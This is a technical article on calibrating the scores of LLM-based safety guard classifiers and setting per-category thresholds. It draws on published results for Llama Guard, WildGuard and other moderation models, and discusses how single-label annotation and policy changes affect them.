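The probability of a category code is harder to interpret, because the guard computes it only after writing "unsafe". If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.8 and the code for violence then has a probability of 0.9, their product, 0.72, is the probability that the guard's list begins with violence. The probability that violence appears anywhere in the list could be higher.

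Even the ranking of the codes at the first step is a poor predictor of which code the model writes next. Ma and colleagues found that language models suppress all but one label at each step. They had Llama 3 models label tweets with emotions. In 48% to 69% of the cases where a model wrote a second label, depending on the model, that label was not the one ranked second at the first step.

They also tried other ways of getting a score for each label. For comments sorted into seven emotions, they added up the differences between the scores and the share of human annotators who chose each emotion. A smaller total is better:

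| Method | Total difference per comment |
|---|---|
| First-step raw score, compared with the score for "none" | 4.71 |
| Separate yes-or-no question for each label | 1.32 |
| Highest probability a label reaches at any step | 1.27 |
| BERT, trained on the labelled comments | 0.63 |

The first three rows are for Llama 3 70B without further training. Taking the highest probability at any step would barely help a guard that always stops after one code, because there is only one step to examine. Asking separate questions avoids that problem.

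*Koa-decision* (2026) proposes training a language model to spread its probability over all relevant labels in a single step. This is faster than generating a list of labels, but the probabilities come from one softmax, so they need another conversion before a deployer can read them as marginal probabilities.

### The first large study of guard calibration

Liu, Huang and colleagues (October 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They measured calibration only for the verdict, because the guards and datasets used different harm taxonomies.

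On ordinary prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a guard from the HarmBench project. Several guards, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave most answers with over 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that guards tend to be overconfident.

Overconfidence can't explain all of their results. On 239 HarmBench prompts, all harmful, the first Llama Guard missed 49.8% but had an ECE of 68.1%. Even if the guard were completely certain of every mistake, overconfidence could add at most 49.8 percentage points to the ECE. The rest must come from correct answers with too little confidence, or from some quirk in the measurement.

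Calibration was much worse on prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. The six guards that can judge prompts had an average ECE of 51% on them, compared with 20% on the responses to the same prompts. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response, and WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen but 37.3% for responses from Koala. Some of that variation is probably noise, because each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses and small samples tend to inflate ECE.

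### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, $T$, before the softmax or sigmoid. For a sigmoid, the new score is

$$\sigma(s/T)$$

A $T$ above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 moves them away. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled texts the guard hasn't trained on. For a verdict, the method never changes the order of the texts, and it never changes the answer, since no score crosses 0.5.

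Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. The developer gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the answers' probabilities as bias. Llama Guard 2 gave "safe" a probability of 98.9% for a single space. The method divides each answer's probability by its value for the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A prompt that Llama Guard 2 had given a 30% probability of "unsafe" would then get 97%, so the method can reverse verdicts.

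Both methods helped only a little. Temperature scaling, fitted on one benchmark, XSTest, lowered ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Contextual calibration lowered ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by at most 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. It also worsened calibration on responses for seven of the nine guards. It helped most on jailbreaks, where it lowered the average ECE on prompts from 51% to 44%.

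### Newer guards, still measured on verdicts

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report ECE for more recent guards. The averages cover seven datasets:

| Guard | Average | OpenAI moderation set | XSTest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 15.5% | 3.4% |
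| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 26.9% | 3.2% |

LLaDA-Guard is their own model. It hides some of the text's words and compares how well it predicts them under the label "safe" and under "unsafe".

Qwen3Guard's 26.9% may partly reflect a difference in policy. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, while OpenAI's annotators may have considered many of the same texts acceptable. A guard's calibration can therefore vary widely depending on which team labeled the texts.

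Measured calibration depends heavily on the setup. Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI set, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. Neither paper explains the difference.

Pham and colleagues also tested that guard on logs of AI agents using tools and on texts to be judged against custom policies. It hadn't trained on either kind of input, and its ECE was 40% to 49%. They then trained it on 1,000 cases, each presented in several formats, and penalized it when it was more confident about one format than its results on the others justified. ECE fell to between 6% and 10%. When they replaced the penalty with temperature scaling, ECE was 12% to 22%.

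Temperature scaling works better when a guard's scores are fairly spread out between 0 and 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that, for a guard that outputs only a label, a single temperature lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. A guard that wrote out its reasoning first had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which leaves temperature scaling almost nothing to adjust.

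All of these results are for verdicts. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), on safety monitors that read a model's internal activations, reports accuracy for each kind of harm but only an overall ECE. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) calibrates each category separately. It compares a text with typical safe and unsafe examples, then adjusts the result with an offset and a scale for each category. This makes scores easier to compare across categories, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% probability.

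Good calibration of the verdict says little about the categories, because single-label annotation leaves gaps only in the category labels.

### Calibrated to the label, too low for the harm

If annotators never record a harm that is absent, a category's picked-label probability $q$ is its marginal probability $m$ times $r$, the probability that an annotator records the category when it applies:

$$q = m \times r$$

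Since $r$ can't exceed 1, $q$ is never higher than $m$. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* includes the same condition in its problem definition by allowing a 1 in a recorded row of labels only where the complete row also has a 1. Errors from missing labels therefore always lower the scores.

A calibration test on single-label data compares the guard's scores with $q$. If the guard has learned $q$ perfectly, its ECE is zero, no matter how far $q$ is below $m$. Testing on held-out texts doesn't reveal this gap either, because the same annotators labelled them under the same rule.

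Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 texts and the guard's scores for physical harm fall into two groups. Annotators recorded physical harm in two thirds of the texts where it applied, and chose another harm in the rest:

| | High-scoring texts | Low-scoring texts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 200 | 800 |
| Physical harm recorded | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) |
| Physical harm present | 180 (90%) | 120 (15%) |
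| Score before temperature scaling | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Score after temperature scaling | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The guard is overconfident at first, with an ECE of 9% against the recorded labels. The best temperature, 2, makes both scores match the recorded frequencies exactly and reduces the ECE to zero. The developer would reasonably conclude that the scores are now correct.

Against complete labels, the ECE is still 10%. Physical harm is present in 90% of the high-scoring texts, but temperature scaling has lowered their score from 0.69 to 0.60, further from the correct 0.90. If the guard had given scores of 0.60 and 0.10 from the start, the best temperature would have been 1, which leaves scores unchanged. Using more held-out texts of the same kind would give the same wrong result.

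The gap between a category's score and its probability of being present can differ between categories and between texts, especially when a guideline ranks harms. Two categories with the same score can therefore have very different probabilities of being present. Positive weights in the training loss may hide this problem in some categories, but developers usually choose these weights based on how rare a category is, which has no fixed relation to how often annotators leave it out.

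### What a fully labelled sample can repair

A developer can measure the gap by having annotators mark every category that applies in a sample of texts. A quick check needs only the average number of harms per unsafe text. On single-label data, calibrated category scores for unsafe texts add up to about 1 per text. If the full labels average 1.6 harms per unsafe text, the scores are too low by about 38% overall.

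To correct a category, the developer fits a new curve from its scores to the complete labels. Temperature scaling is a poor choice here because it can't raise high and low scores at the same time. Even with complete labels for the 1,000 texts above, the best temperature would give scores of about 0.58 and 0.14, when the correct ones are 0.90 and 0.15. A curve with a slope and an offset, often called Platt scaling, can do both:

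$$\sigma(a s + b)$$

A slope of 1.51 and an offset of 1.59 turn the scores of 0.60 and 0.10 into 0.90 and 0.15. The fit would be less exact with real scores, because they don't fall into two neat groups.

The sample can be small for common harms. If 90 of 100 texts in a score range involve physical harm, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. But annotators marked child abuse in only 1% of BeaverTails' unsafe judgements, so 500 random unsafe texts with a similar mix of harms would include about five examples. The developer can include more texts with high scores for child abuse, then weight the results to represent the original mix. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a fully labelled set of 100 conversations, which its developers used to choose between prompts for a language model. The 48 flagged conversations have 70 category labels in total, which is too few to fit a separate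 curve for each category.

Some error remains even with a large sample, because texts with the same score can have different probabilities of harm. Suppose that 100 texts score 0.5 for physical harm. Half are ambiguous, with a 50% chance of physical harm and no other possible harm. The other half certainly contain both hate and physical harm, and annotators recorded one at random. Physical harm is present in about 75 of the 100 texts, so the curve would change every score to 0.75. That is correct on average but too high for the first half and too low for the second. A correction that also used the hate score could separate the two halves, because only texts in the second half have a high hate score.

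If annotators always chose hate over physical harm, hateful threats and hateful insults would both score near 1 for hate and near 0 for physical harm, so neither score would distinguish them. If the complete labels showed physical harm in 30% of these texts, the correction would give them all a physical harm score of 0.30. The guard would need better training labels to learn which ones are threats.

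The sample should also come from the deployer's own traffic, and its annotators should follow the deployer's definitions. Liu and colleagues fitted Llama Guard's temperature on two datasets and tested each fit on prompts from WildGuardMix. Fitting on XSTest's 450 prompts lowered ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while fitting on only 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 19.9%.

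## Can each category have its own threshold?

A deployer who can see a guard's category scores can give each category its own threshold. This makes sense because mistakes do more harm in some categories than in others. Missing a message about suicide may leave someone in danger without help, which is worse than letting an insult reach its recipient.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$ and a missed harm costs $c_{FN}$. If a text has the harm with probability $p$, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and ignoring it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The two are equal when $p$ is

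$$t = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

and above that threshold flagging is cheaper. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the deployer doesn't have to express them in money. Here are invented costs for two categories:

| Category | Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Show a helpline number | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Insults | Delete the message | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |

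Suppose a message scores 0.2 for both self-harm and insults. For self-harm, flagging it has an expected loss of 0.8 and ignoring it 3.8, so the system should show the helpline number. For insults, flagging it has an expected loss of 2.4 and ignoring it 0.4, so the message should stay up. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. If a moderator has to review every deletion at a cost of 1, that cost applies to correct deletions as well as false alarms. Counting it for both raises the threshold for insults from 0.60 to 0.80, while counting it only for false alarms raises it to 0.67.

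The formula also works only if the scores are correct probabilities. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a developer can take the threshold directly from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data is representative and large enough. Otherwise, the developer has to tune the threshold on labelled examples.

### Thresholds tuned for F1

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated scores this threshold is half the best achievable F1. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of texts with the harm. Flagging one more text that has probability $s$ of containing the harm adds an average of $2s$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if $s$ is more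 than half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 0.5.

If the guard's best F1 is 0.8 for insults and 0.5 for self-harm, the thresholds that maximize F1 are 0.40 and 0.25. Given the values in the table, the deployer would delete too many messages for insults and miss too many people at risk of self-harm. A threshold of 0.40 would be right if a miss were 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.25 if it were three times as bad. Tuning for F1 therefore weights misses against false alarms by how well the guard detects a category, regardless of how serious the harm is.

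If a guard's scores for a category contain no information, F1 is highest when the guard flags every text. Lipton and colleagues saw something close to this when they tuned for macro-F1 while assigning 26,853 subject terms to medical articles. Their system applied several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The threshold for "Platypus" was about 0.0002. A guard with a long list of rare harms could have the same problem even if its average F1 looked acceptable.

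### Two texts with the same probability of hate

Single-label training creates a problem that no choice of threshold can solve. Suppose a deployer wants to flag every text with at least a 40% chance of being hateful, and two texts each have a 60% chance. In the first, any hate would occur alone, so a perfectly trained guard scores it 0.6 for hate. In the second, any hate would come with violence. If annotators recorded one of the two harms at random, the guard scores that text 0.3 for hate, and a threshold of 0.4 misses it.

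Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 catches both texts, but it also flags texts that the deployer wanted to leave alone:

| Possible content | True probability of hate | Hate score | Violence score | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% hate alone, 40% safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Flag |
| 60% hate with violence, 40% safe | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Flag |
| 30% hate alone, 70% safe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Ignore |
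| 30% hate alone, 30% violence alone, 40% safe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Ignore |

The last three texts have the same hate score but need different decisions, so no single cut-off for hate works. A rule that also used the violence score could separate the second text from the third, but not from the fourth, which has the same scores as the second. The hate score would have to reflect how often the harms occur together, and the guard can learn that only from more complete labels.

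Tuning for F1 has the same problem. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a single threshold can achieve the best possible F1 if the scores rank texts in the order of their true probabilities. That condition fails here because a text with a 60% chance of hate gets the same score as two texts that each have a 30% chance.

A lower threshold would solve the problem if annotators left out hate equally often in every kind of text. If they recorded it half the time, whatever else the text contained, every score would be half its correct value, and a threshold of 0.2 would flag the same texts as a threshold of 0.4 on the correct scores. But annotators can leave out a harm only when they record another one instead, so the omission rate is zero for texts with one harm and higher for texts with several.

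### What a tuning set needs

A deployer who tunes thresholds needs many harmless texts, because harm is much rarer in real traffic than in most labelled datasets. Suppose that at some threshold a guard catches 90% of self-harm texts and wrongly flags 1% of all others. The second column uses the rate of 0.04% that Markov and colleagues found in prompts from OpenAI's users:

| | Balanced tuning set | One million real prompts |
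|---|---|---|
| Texts with self-harm | 1,000 | 400 |
| Other texts | 1,000 | 999,600 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 360 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,996 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 3.5% |

The same difference makes the scores too high. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability when a category becomes rarer or more common. It assumes that texts with the harm and texts without it each still resemble their counterparts in the training data. If 10% of the training texts involved self-harm, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 3% in traffic where the rate is 0.04%. To apply the cost-based threshold of 0.05, the deployer would need to set the cut-off on the original scores at 0.94.

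The tuning set also needs complete labels. Missing labels make a guard that names several harms look less precise than it is. A deployer who requires a precision of 0.90 might then raise the threshold needlessly, causing the guard to miss more real harm.

Rare categories make tuning unreliable even with perfect labels. If a tuning set has ten self-harm texts and the guard catches nine, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The threshold that looks best on so few examples may have scored well by chance. Lipton and colleagues simulated a classifier whose scores were useless. Flagging everything gives such a classifier its best F1, but when the category was rare, tuning usually produced a threshold that flagged almost nothing, even with a million examples.

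Because harmful examples are rare, Markov and colleagues chose which texts to label. Besides a random sample, they gave annotators texts with scores that were high or near 0.5, which turned up as many as 22 times more harmful examples than random sampling did. A deployer can build a tuning set the same way, but has to weight the results to match real traffic. If there are too few examples even for this, it may be safer to leave a threshold at its default, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues did when they kept 0.5 for all seven categories.

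### How false alarms add up

If any category can block a text, the false alarms accumulate. With twelve independent categories that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, the share blocked is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} = 0.114$$

or 11.4%. The share would be 12% if no two categories ever flagged the same harmless text, and 1% if they always flagged the same ones.

DuoGuard works this way by default. According to Mozilla.ai's reference page *DuoGuard*, a text fails if any of its twelve scores is above 0.5. In tests on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, its false alarm rates were 2.8% and 24.2%. Those figures don't show how many of the false alarms came from having many categories.

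If each of the 29 categories in *PGuard* wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, together they would block about 25% of those texts. Its versions blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of ordinary text prompts on average. If the categories were independent and equally prone to error, each would have a false alarm rate below 0.2%.

To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1% with twelve independent categories, a deployer can allow each about 0.08%. The allowances can also differ, with 0.5% for self-harm and about 0.045% for each of the other eleven, for example. Checking such low rates takes a lot of harmless text, since a category with a rate of 0.08% would produce only about eight false alarms in 10,000 harmless texts. If a deployer tests 500 harmless texts and sees no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

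A separate verdict output avoids the accumulation but may contradict the categories. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a guard used by Singapore's government that has a classifier for each of six harms and another for the verdict. The verdict and the categories disagreed on about 4% of texts. Using the highest category score as the verdict would have removed the disagreements, but the separate classifier performed better, so they kept it. Changing one category's threshold doesn't affect a separate verdict, so a deployer who wants to tolerate insults has to base the decision on the category scores.

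### Choosing all the thresholds together

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) sets all the thresholds together, because the categories jointly determine what a system blocks. The deployer first writes a policy as a logical rule. A children's platform, for example, might remove an image if it shows a child and either a weapon or violence. The method then searches for the thresholds that catch the most harmful content while keeping precision above a chosen level.

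Most training methods improve a number by following the slope of the loss, but a threshold gives them no slope to follow. Moving it slightly changes nothing until it passes a text's score, and then the decision flips. Son and colleagues replace this jump with a smooth ramp when they calculate the slope, so texts with scores near the threshold show which way to move it. They first convert each category's scores to ranks, because scores in different categories can be spread out very differently. The loss is

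$$-\text{recall} + \alpha \max(\text{required precision} - \text{precision},\ 0)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives a heavier penalty for missing the required precision. The search takes a few seconds and leaves the classifier unchanged.

They tested the method on Korean comments with nine kinds of hate speech, in two tasks. The first was to block a comment if any category passed its threshold. The second was to clear a comment as harmless, without human review, only if none did. The table shows recall, which for the second task is the share of harmless comments cleared:

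| Task | Required precision | 0.5 for every category | One category at a time | Model trained for the policy | Joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.90 | 0.907 | 0.673 | 0.907 | 0.944 |
| Block | 0.95 | Failed | 0.488 | 0.869 | 0.851 |
| Block | 0.975 | Failed | 0.322 | 0.786 | 0.745 |
| Clear | 0.90 | Failed | Failed | 0.276 | 0.308 |
| Clear | 0.95 | Failed | Failed | 0.168 | 0.168 |
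| Clear | 0.975 | Failed | Failed | 0.024 | 0.144 |

"Failed" means the method didn't reach the required precision. Joint optimisation did much better than tuning one category at a time, but a model trained for the specific policy was still better for blocking at the two higher precision levels. The joint figures are the best results from three values of $\alpha$. Son and colleagues also appear to have tuned and scored the thresholds on the same comments, so results on new comments would probably be somewhat worse.

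Another dataset contained 23,596 items from Azar, a social discovery app, labelled by professional moderators. At a precision of 0.985, jointly optimised thresholds had 6.5% higher recall than those set by the company's experts. This is a relative gain, so if the experts' thresholds caught 50% of the harmful items, the new ones would catch about 53%.

The method requires only a record of whether each tuning text breaks the policy, not which harms it contains. If the policy blocks everything unsafe, single-label data is enough, because it records this correctly. But if the policy allows some harms and blocks others, as on the crime fiction platform, a single label can lead to the wrong verdict. Joint optimisation also leaves each category with one cut-off, so it can't separate texts that have the same scores but different probabilities of hate.

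More recent guards use simpler methods. *PGuard* has a threshold for each category, set on held-out data, with separate values for prompts and responses and for text and images. The thresholds range from 10% to 99%, and they don't transfer between guards. For text prompts about the corruption of minors, three versions built on the same chatbot have thresholds of 87%, 83% and 37%. In another version, 20 of the 29 thresholds for prompts with images are 10%, the lowest value in any version, which suggests that 10% was the lower limit of the search.

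Low thresholds have the useful side effect of letting this guard assign two labels from the same group. Two categories in a group can't both pass 50%, but both can pass 10%, so a message that insults and threatens someone can receive both labels.

### What moderation services let deployers adjust

OpenAI gives developers a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. In its guide, OpenAI recommends treating the scores as signals for the developer's own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time", because it plans to keep upgrading the model. The same threshold could therefore block more or less content after an update.

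The guide describes the scores as the model's confidence. An earlier version, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, told developers not to interpret them as probabilities. A developer who wants to use the cost formula should therefore first check the scores against fully labelled texts. If a developer sends only an image, the service also returns 0 for hate, harassment and other categories that it can check only in text, so no threshold will catch a hateful image.

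A lower threshold helps only if the scores separate harmful content from harmless content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested image moderation services at their default thresholds and at stricter ones. With the stricter thresholds, Amazon Rekognition's recall for sexually explicit images rose substantially, to 81.5%. For self-harm, OpenAI's recall rose only slightly, to 19.7%, while its precision fell from 93.3% to 80.0%.

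Some harms have no score of their own, so they can't have their own threshold. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of moderation systems, OpenAI's service detected 46% of harmful examples about privacy, which isn't one of the service's 13 categories.

In other cases, the score exists but nobody has written a rule for it. The social network Bluesky automatically compares category scores from the company Hive with fixed thresholds. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found harmful posts that narrowly missed a threshold, and others that had near-maximum scores in categories for which Bluesky had no rule. Lowering thresholds could catch the first group but not the second.

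Mistral AI, a French AI company, lets developers set thresholds in their requests. An example in *Mistral Moderation 2411*, the page for an older model, sets the thresholds for sexual content and self-harm at 0.1, so the service blocks a text that scores 0.3 for sexual content. For the newer model, Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* recommends declaring rules in the request, but developers who want full control can also get raw scores.

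Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service can place a text in several categories and gives each its own severity rating, according to *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*. Deployers can adjust the severity threshold separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. But severity measures how bad the content is, not how likely the category is to apply, so the cost formula can't be used to set these thresholds. Deployers should also check the direction of the scale, because Microsoft calls the setting that flags low severity and above the "least restrictive", although it flags the most content.

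### Guards that return only a code

A guard that returns only category codes has a built-in cut-off that the deployer can't change. The deployer can ignore a code or act on it, but can't lower the threshold for self-harm. Suppose that after writing "unsafe", a guard gives the code for violence a probability of 0.7 and the code for self-harm 0.3. If it always writes the most probable code and then stops, the deployer sees only "violence", even if the right threshold for self-harm is 0.05.

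*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a guard with an adjustable threshold, similarly argues that deployers can't adjust Qwen3Guard's sensitivity continuously or by category because the model writes its classification as text. This is true of the written answer, but anyone who runs the open model can also read the probabilities of the words, as Lek and colleagues did to measure its calibration. The threshold in *OpenGuardrails* applies to the probability that the first word is "unsafe", so it changes the strictness of the verdict for every harm at once.

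A single risk score has the same limitation. The guard in *FlexGuard* (2026) rates each text from 0 to 100, and the paper suggests cut-offs of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. Deployers with a small labelled set can instead choose the cut-off with the best F1 on it. Either way, a deployer who wants to be strict about self-harm also has to be strict about insults.

A deployer can get separate scores from a guard that writes text by running it once per category, as Inan and colleagues did with Llama Guard. Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* shows the same approach. For the question "Does this content promote physical violence?", Shieldstral gives a score of 0.986 to a user's message asking how to hurt someone without being caught. A second question about fraud would produce its own score, and the deployer could apply a different threshold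 to it.

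## What happens when a deployer changes the policy?

A deployer can change a policy by switching a category off, merging two categories or splitting one. If the stored labels include every harm in each text, a short program can update them when the deployer switches off or merges categories. The program can get even these changes wrong if annotators recorded only one harm per text. After a split, people or models have to reread some of the texts.

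Suppose the crime fiction platform switches off the hateful and violent content category. The program deletes that column from the neighbour prompt's label row. The multi-label row still has a 1 for both physical harm and fraud, so the prompt is still labelled unsafe, but the single-label row now contains only zeros, so the prompt's label changes to safe.

To merge the categories "hateful or violent content" and "physical harm", the program writes a 1 in the merged column if either original column has a 1. The merged label is then correct in both the single-label and multi-label rows. If the annotator had recorded fraud instead, the single-label row would incorrectly have a 0 in the merged column.

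The landlord conversations show how large the errors can be. Of the 1,000 conversations, 100 involve only harassment, 500 involve harassment and violence, and 400 involve only fraud. The table counts the conversations that the program would mark after each change:

| Change | Complete labels | One label picked at random | Violence always picked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe after switching off harassment | 900 | 650 | 900 |
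| Unsafe after switching off violence | 1,000 | 750 | 500 |
| In a merged category of harassment and violence | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| In a merged category of violence and fraud | 900 | 650 | 900 |

Merging harassment and violence works with any of these labels. The two harms overlap only with each other, so whichever one the annotator recorded belongs to the merged category. A merged category omits conversations that belong in it when their recorded label lies outside it, which is why the merger of violence and fraud is missing 250 conversations.

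When annotators always give violence priority, switching off violence mislabels 500 harassing conversations as safe. Switching off harassment causes no such errors, but only because harassment and fraud never occur together in this data. Under a fixed order, only the lowest category is always safe to switch off, since annotators use it only for texts with no other harm. In Llama Guard's guidelines, that category is criminal planning.

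A deployer who merges two harm categories can't calculate the merged category's exact probability from a multi-label guard's scores alone. If the guard gives violence a probability of 0.5 and fraud 0.4, the probability that at least one applies could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how much the two overlap. A single-label guard's probabilities can be added, but the sum is too low whenever content fits the merged category and annotators recorded a harm outside it instead.

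Splitting a category always takes new annotation, but complete labels reduce the amount. If the deployer splits violence into threats and instructions, annotators need to read only the 500 violent conversations, because a conversation without violence contains neither. With randomly picked labels, only 250 of those 500 are recorded as violence, so annotators also have to search the other 750 conversations for the rest.

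Developers can prepare for a deployer splitting a category by storing labels that are finer than the categories the guard outputs. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* has 2,940 subcategories, so separating arson from other violence takes only a lookup. But a language model wrote each prompt to fit one subcategory, so if a prompt written for arson also mentions cheating an insurer, a lookup will miss the fraud.

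### How Llama Guard learns to ignore a category

Llama Guard reads its categories as part of its input, so a deployer can switch one off by deleting it from the text. The guard should then judge the conversation by the remaining categories alone. Inan and colleagues encouraged this by altering training examples in two ways:

- They removed a random number of categories that the example didn't violate and kept the original answer.
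- They removed every category that the example did violate and changed the answer to "safe".

They also shuffled the category numbers between examples, so that the guard had to read the definitions and couldn't memorise which number meant what.

Removing categories that seem irrelevant to an example does no harm, even if its labels are incomplete. If annotators recorded violence but missed fraud, and the program happens to remove fraud from the policy, the answer "unsafe, violence" becomes complete.

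Removing the violated categories is riskier. A user might ask for help beating up a pensioner and emptying her bank account with forged cheques. The annotator can record only one category and chooses violence. The program removes violence from the policy, leaves the category that covers fraud, and changes the answer to "safe". The guard then learns to label a request for help with fraud as safe under a policy that forbids fraud.

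If 40% of the examples altered this way contain a second harm that the policy still covers, 40% of the new "safe" answers are wrong. The 40% is an assumption, and the error itself is inferred from the published procedure. Nobody has reported the real share, but Meta could estimate it by relabelling a few hundred of the altered examples.

Single-label annotation normally leaves the verdict correct, but under this procedure a missing label can make it wrong. How much the guard learns from the error depends on how consistently annotators chose the same label. If they sometimes recorded fraud for similar texts, some examples without violence in the policy still have the answer "unsafe", so the guard sees conflicting answers. If they always recorded violence, all of these examples have the same wrong answer.

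In Llama Guard's policy, criminal planning includes fraud but applies only when no other category does. While the policy includes violence, the correct label for the request about the pensioner is therefore "violence" alone. If a deployer removes violence, the correct label becomes criminal planning, which even a perfect annotator would not have recorded. The definition of criminal planning also still assigns encouragement of violence to the removed category. A developer who expects deployers to switch categories off should define each one without reference to the others.

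If the definitions were independent and the labels complete, the program would remove both violence and fraud, and "safe" would be correct. A developer who has only single labels could show another model each altered example with the shortened policy, and discard any it considers unsafe.

### Tests with categories removed

Inan and colleagues came close to testing removal when they evaluated Llama Guard on each category with the other five left out of the policy. For prompts, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.692 for sexual content to 0.944 for controlled substances. However, the test labels also recorded only one harm per text, so a guard that called the request about the pensioner safe under a policy that covered only criminal planning would have been scored as correct.

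The Llama Guard paper reports tests of the model on OpenAI's moderation set with different policy texts. The verdict score was 0.837 with Llama Guard's own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus two to four examples of each. The policy text made little difference, perhaps because both policies forbid mostly the same things. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the guard would handle a policy that permits something it learned to block.

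Adding an unusual category to the policy can fail too. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the developer celmore25 wrote a policy against discussing politics or competitors of the bank JP Morgan. Llama Guard 2 kept answering "safe" when a user asked about saving with Goldman Sachs. Meta's team replied that the guard's ability to handle unfamiliar categories "could still be limited". Naming Goldman Sachs in the policy raised the probability of "unsafe" from 0.020 to 0.148. Adding a note that the conversation engaged with a competitor raised it only to 0.202.

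*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard from Ant Group for text and images, reports the most direct test of removal. The test used 1,000 examples that were harmful under the standard policy and 1,000 that were harmless. Each came with a short list of rules that alone determined the correct answer. The shares below are calculated from the published accuracies, which count an answer in the wrong format as an error. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model given the same rules.

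| Example | Should be flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally harmful, and a new rule forbids it | 100% | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Normally harmful, but no rule forbids it | 0% | 26.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Normally harmless, but a new rule forbids it | 100% | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Normally harmless, and no rule forbids it | 0% | 5.6% | 10.8% | 8.4% |

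In the second row, where the deployer has switched a category off, SingGuard still blocked 28% to 32% of the content that the new policy allowed, slightly more than the general model did. With 500 examples per row, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

But Qwen3-VL-8B did well in that row partly because it flags less of everything. A better measure of how well a guard follows a policy is how much its answers change when the relevant rule is present. Including the rule raised the share of normally harmful content flagged by 48 percentage points for the slow version of SingGuard and by 26 for Qwen3-VL-8B. SingGuard therefore responds much more to the rules, but it still applies its old standards when a policy has dropped them.

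### Judging each text and policy as a pair

A policy-conditioned guard takes a policy as part of its input and classifies the text against that policy only. Each training example pairs a text with a policy and gives the answer for that pair. The neighbour prompt can appear once with a policy against physical harm and the answer "yes", again with a policy against fraud and the answer "yes", and a third time with a policy against adult content and the answer "no", so nobody has to choose between the harms. The developer can leave out any pair that nobody has judged, so that a missing judgement isn't treated as a "no".

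This advantage disappears if a program creates the pairs from single labels. A prompt labeled only as hateful would then get the answer "no" for physical harm and for fraud. Llama Guard is also policy-conditioned, and its altered examples show how this error can enter the training data.

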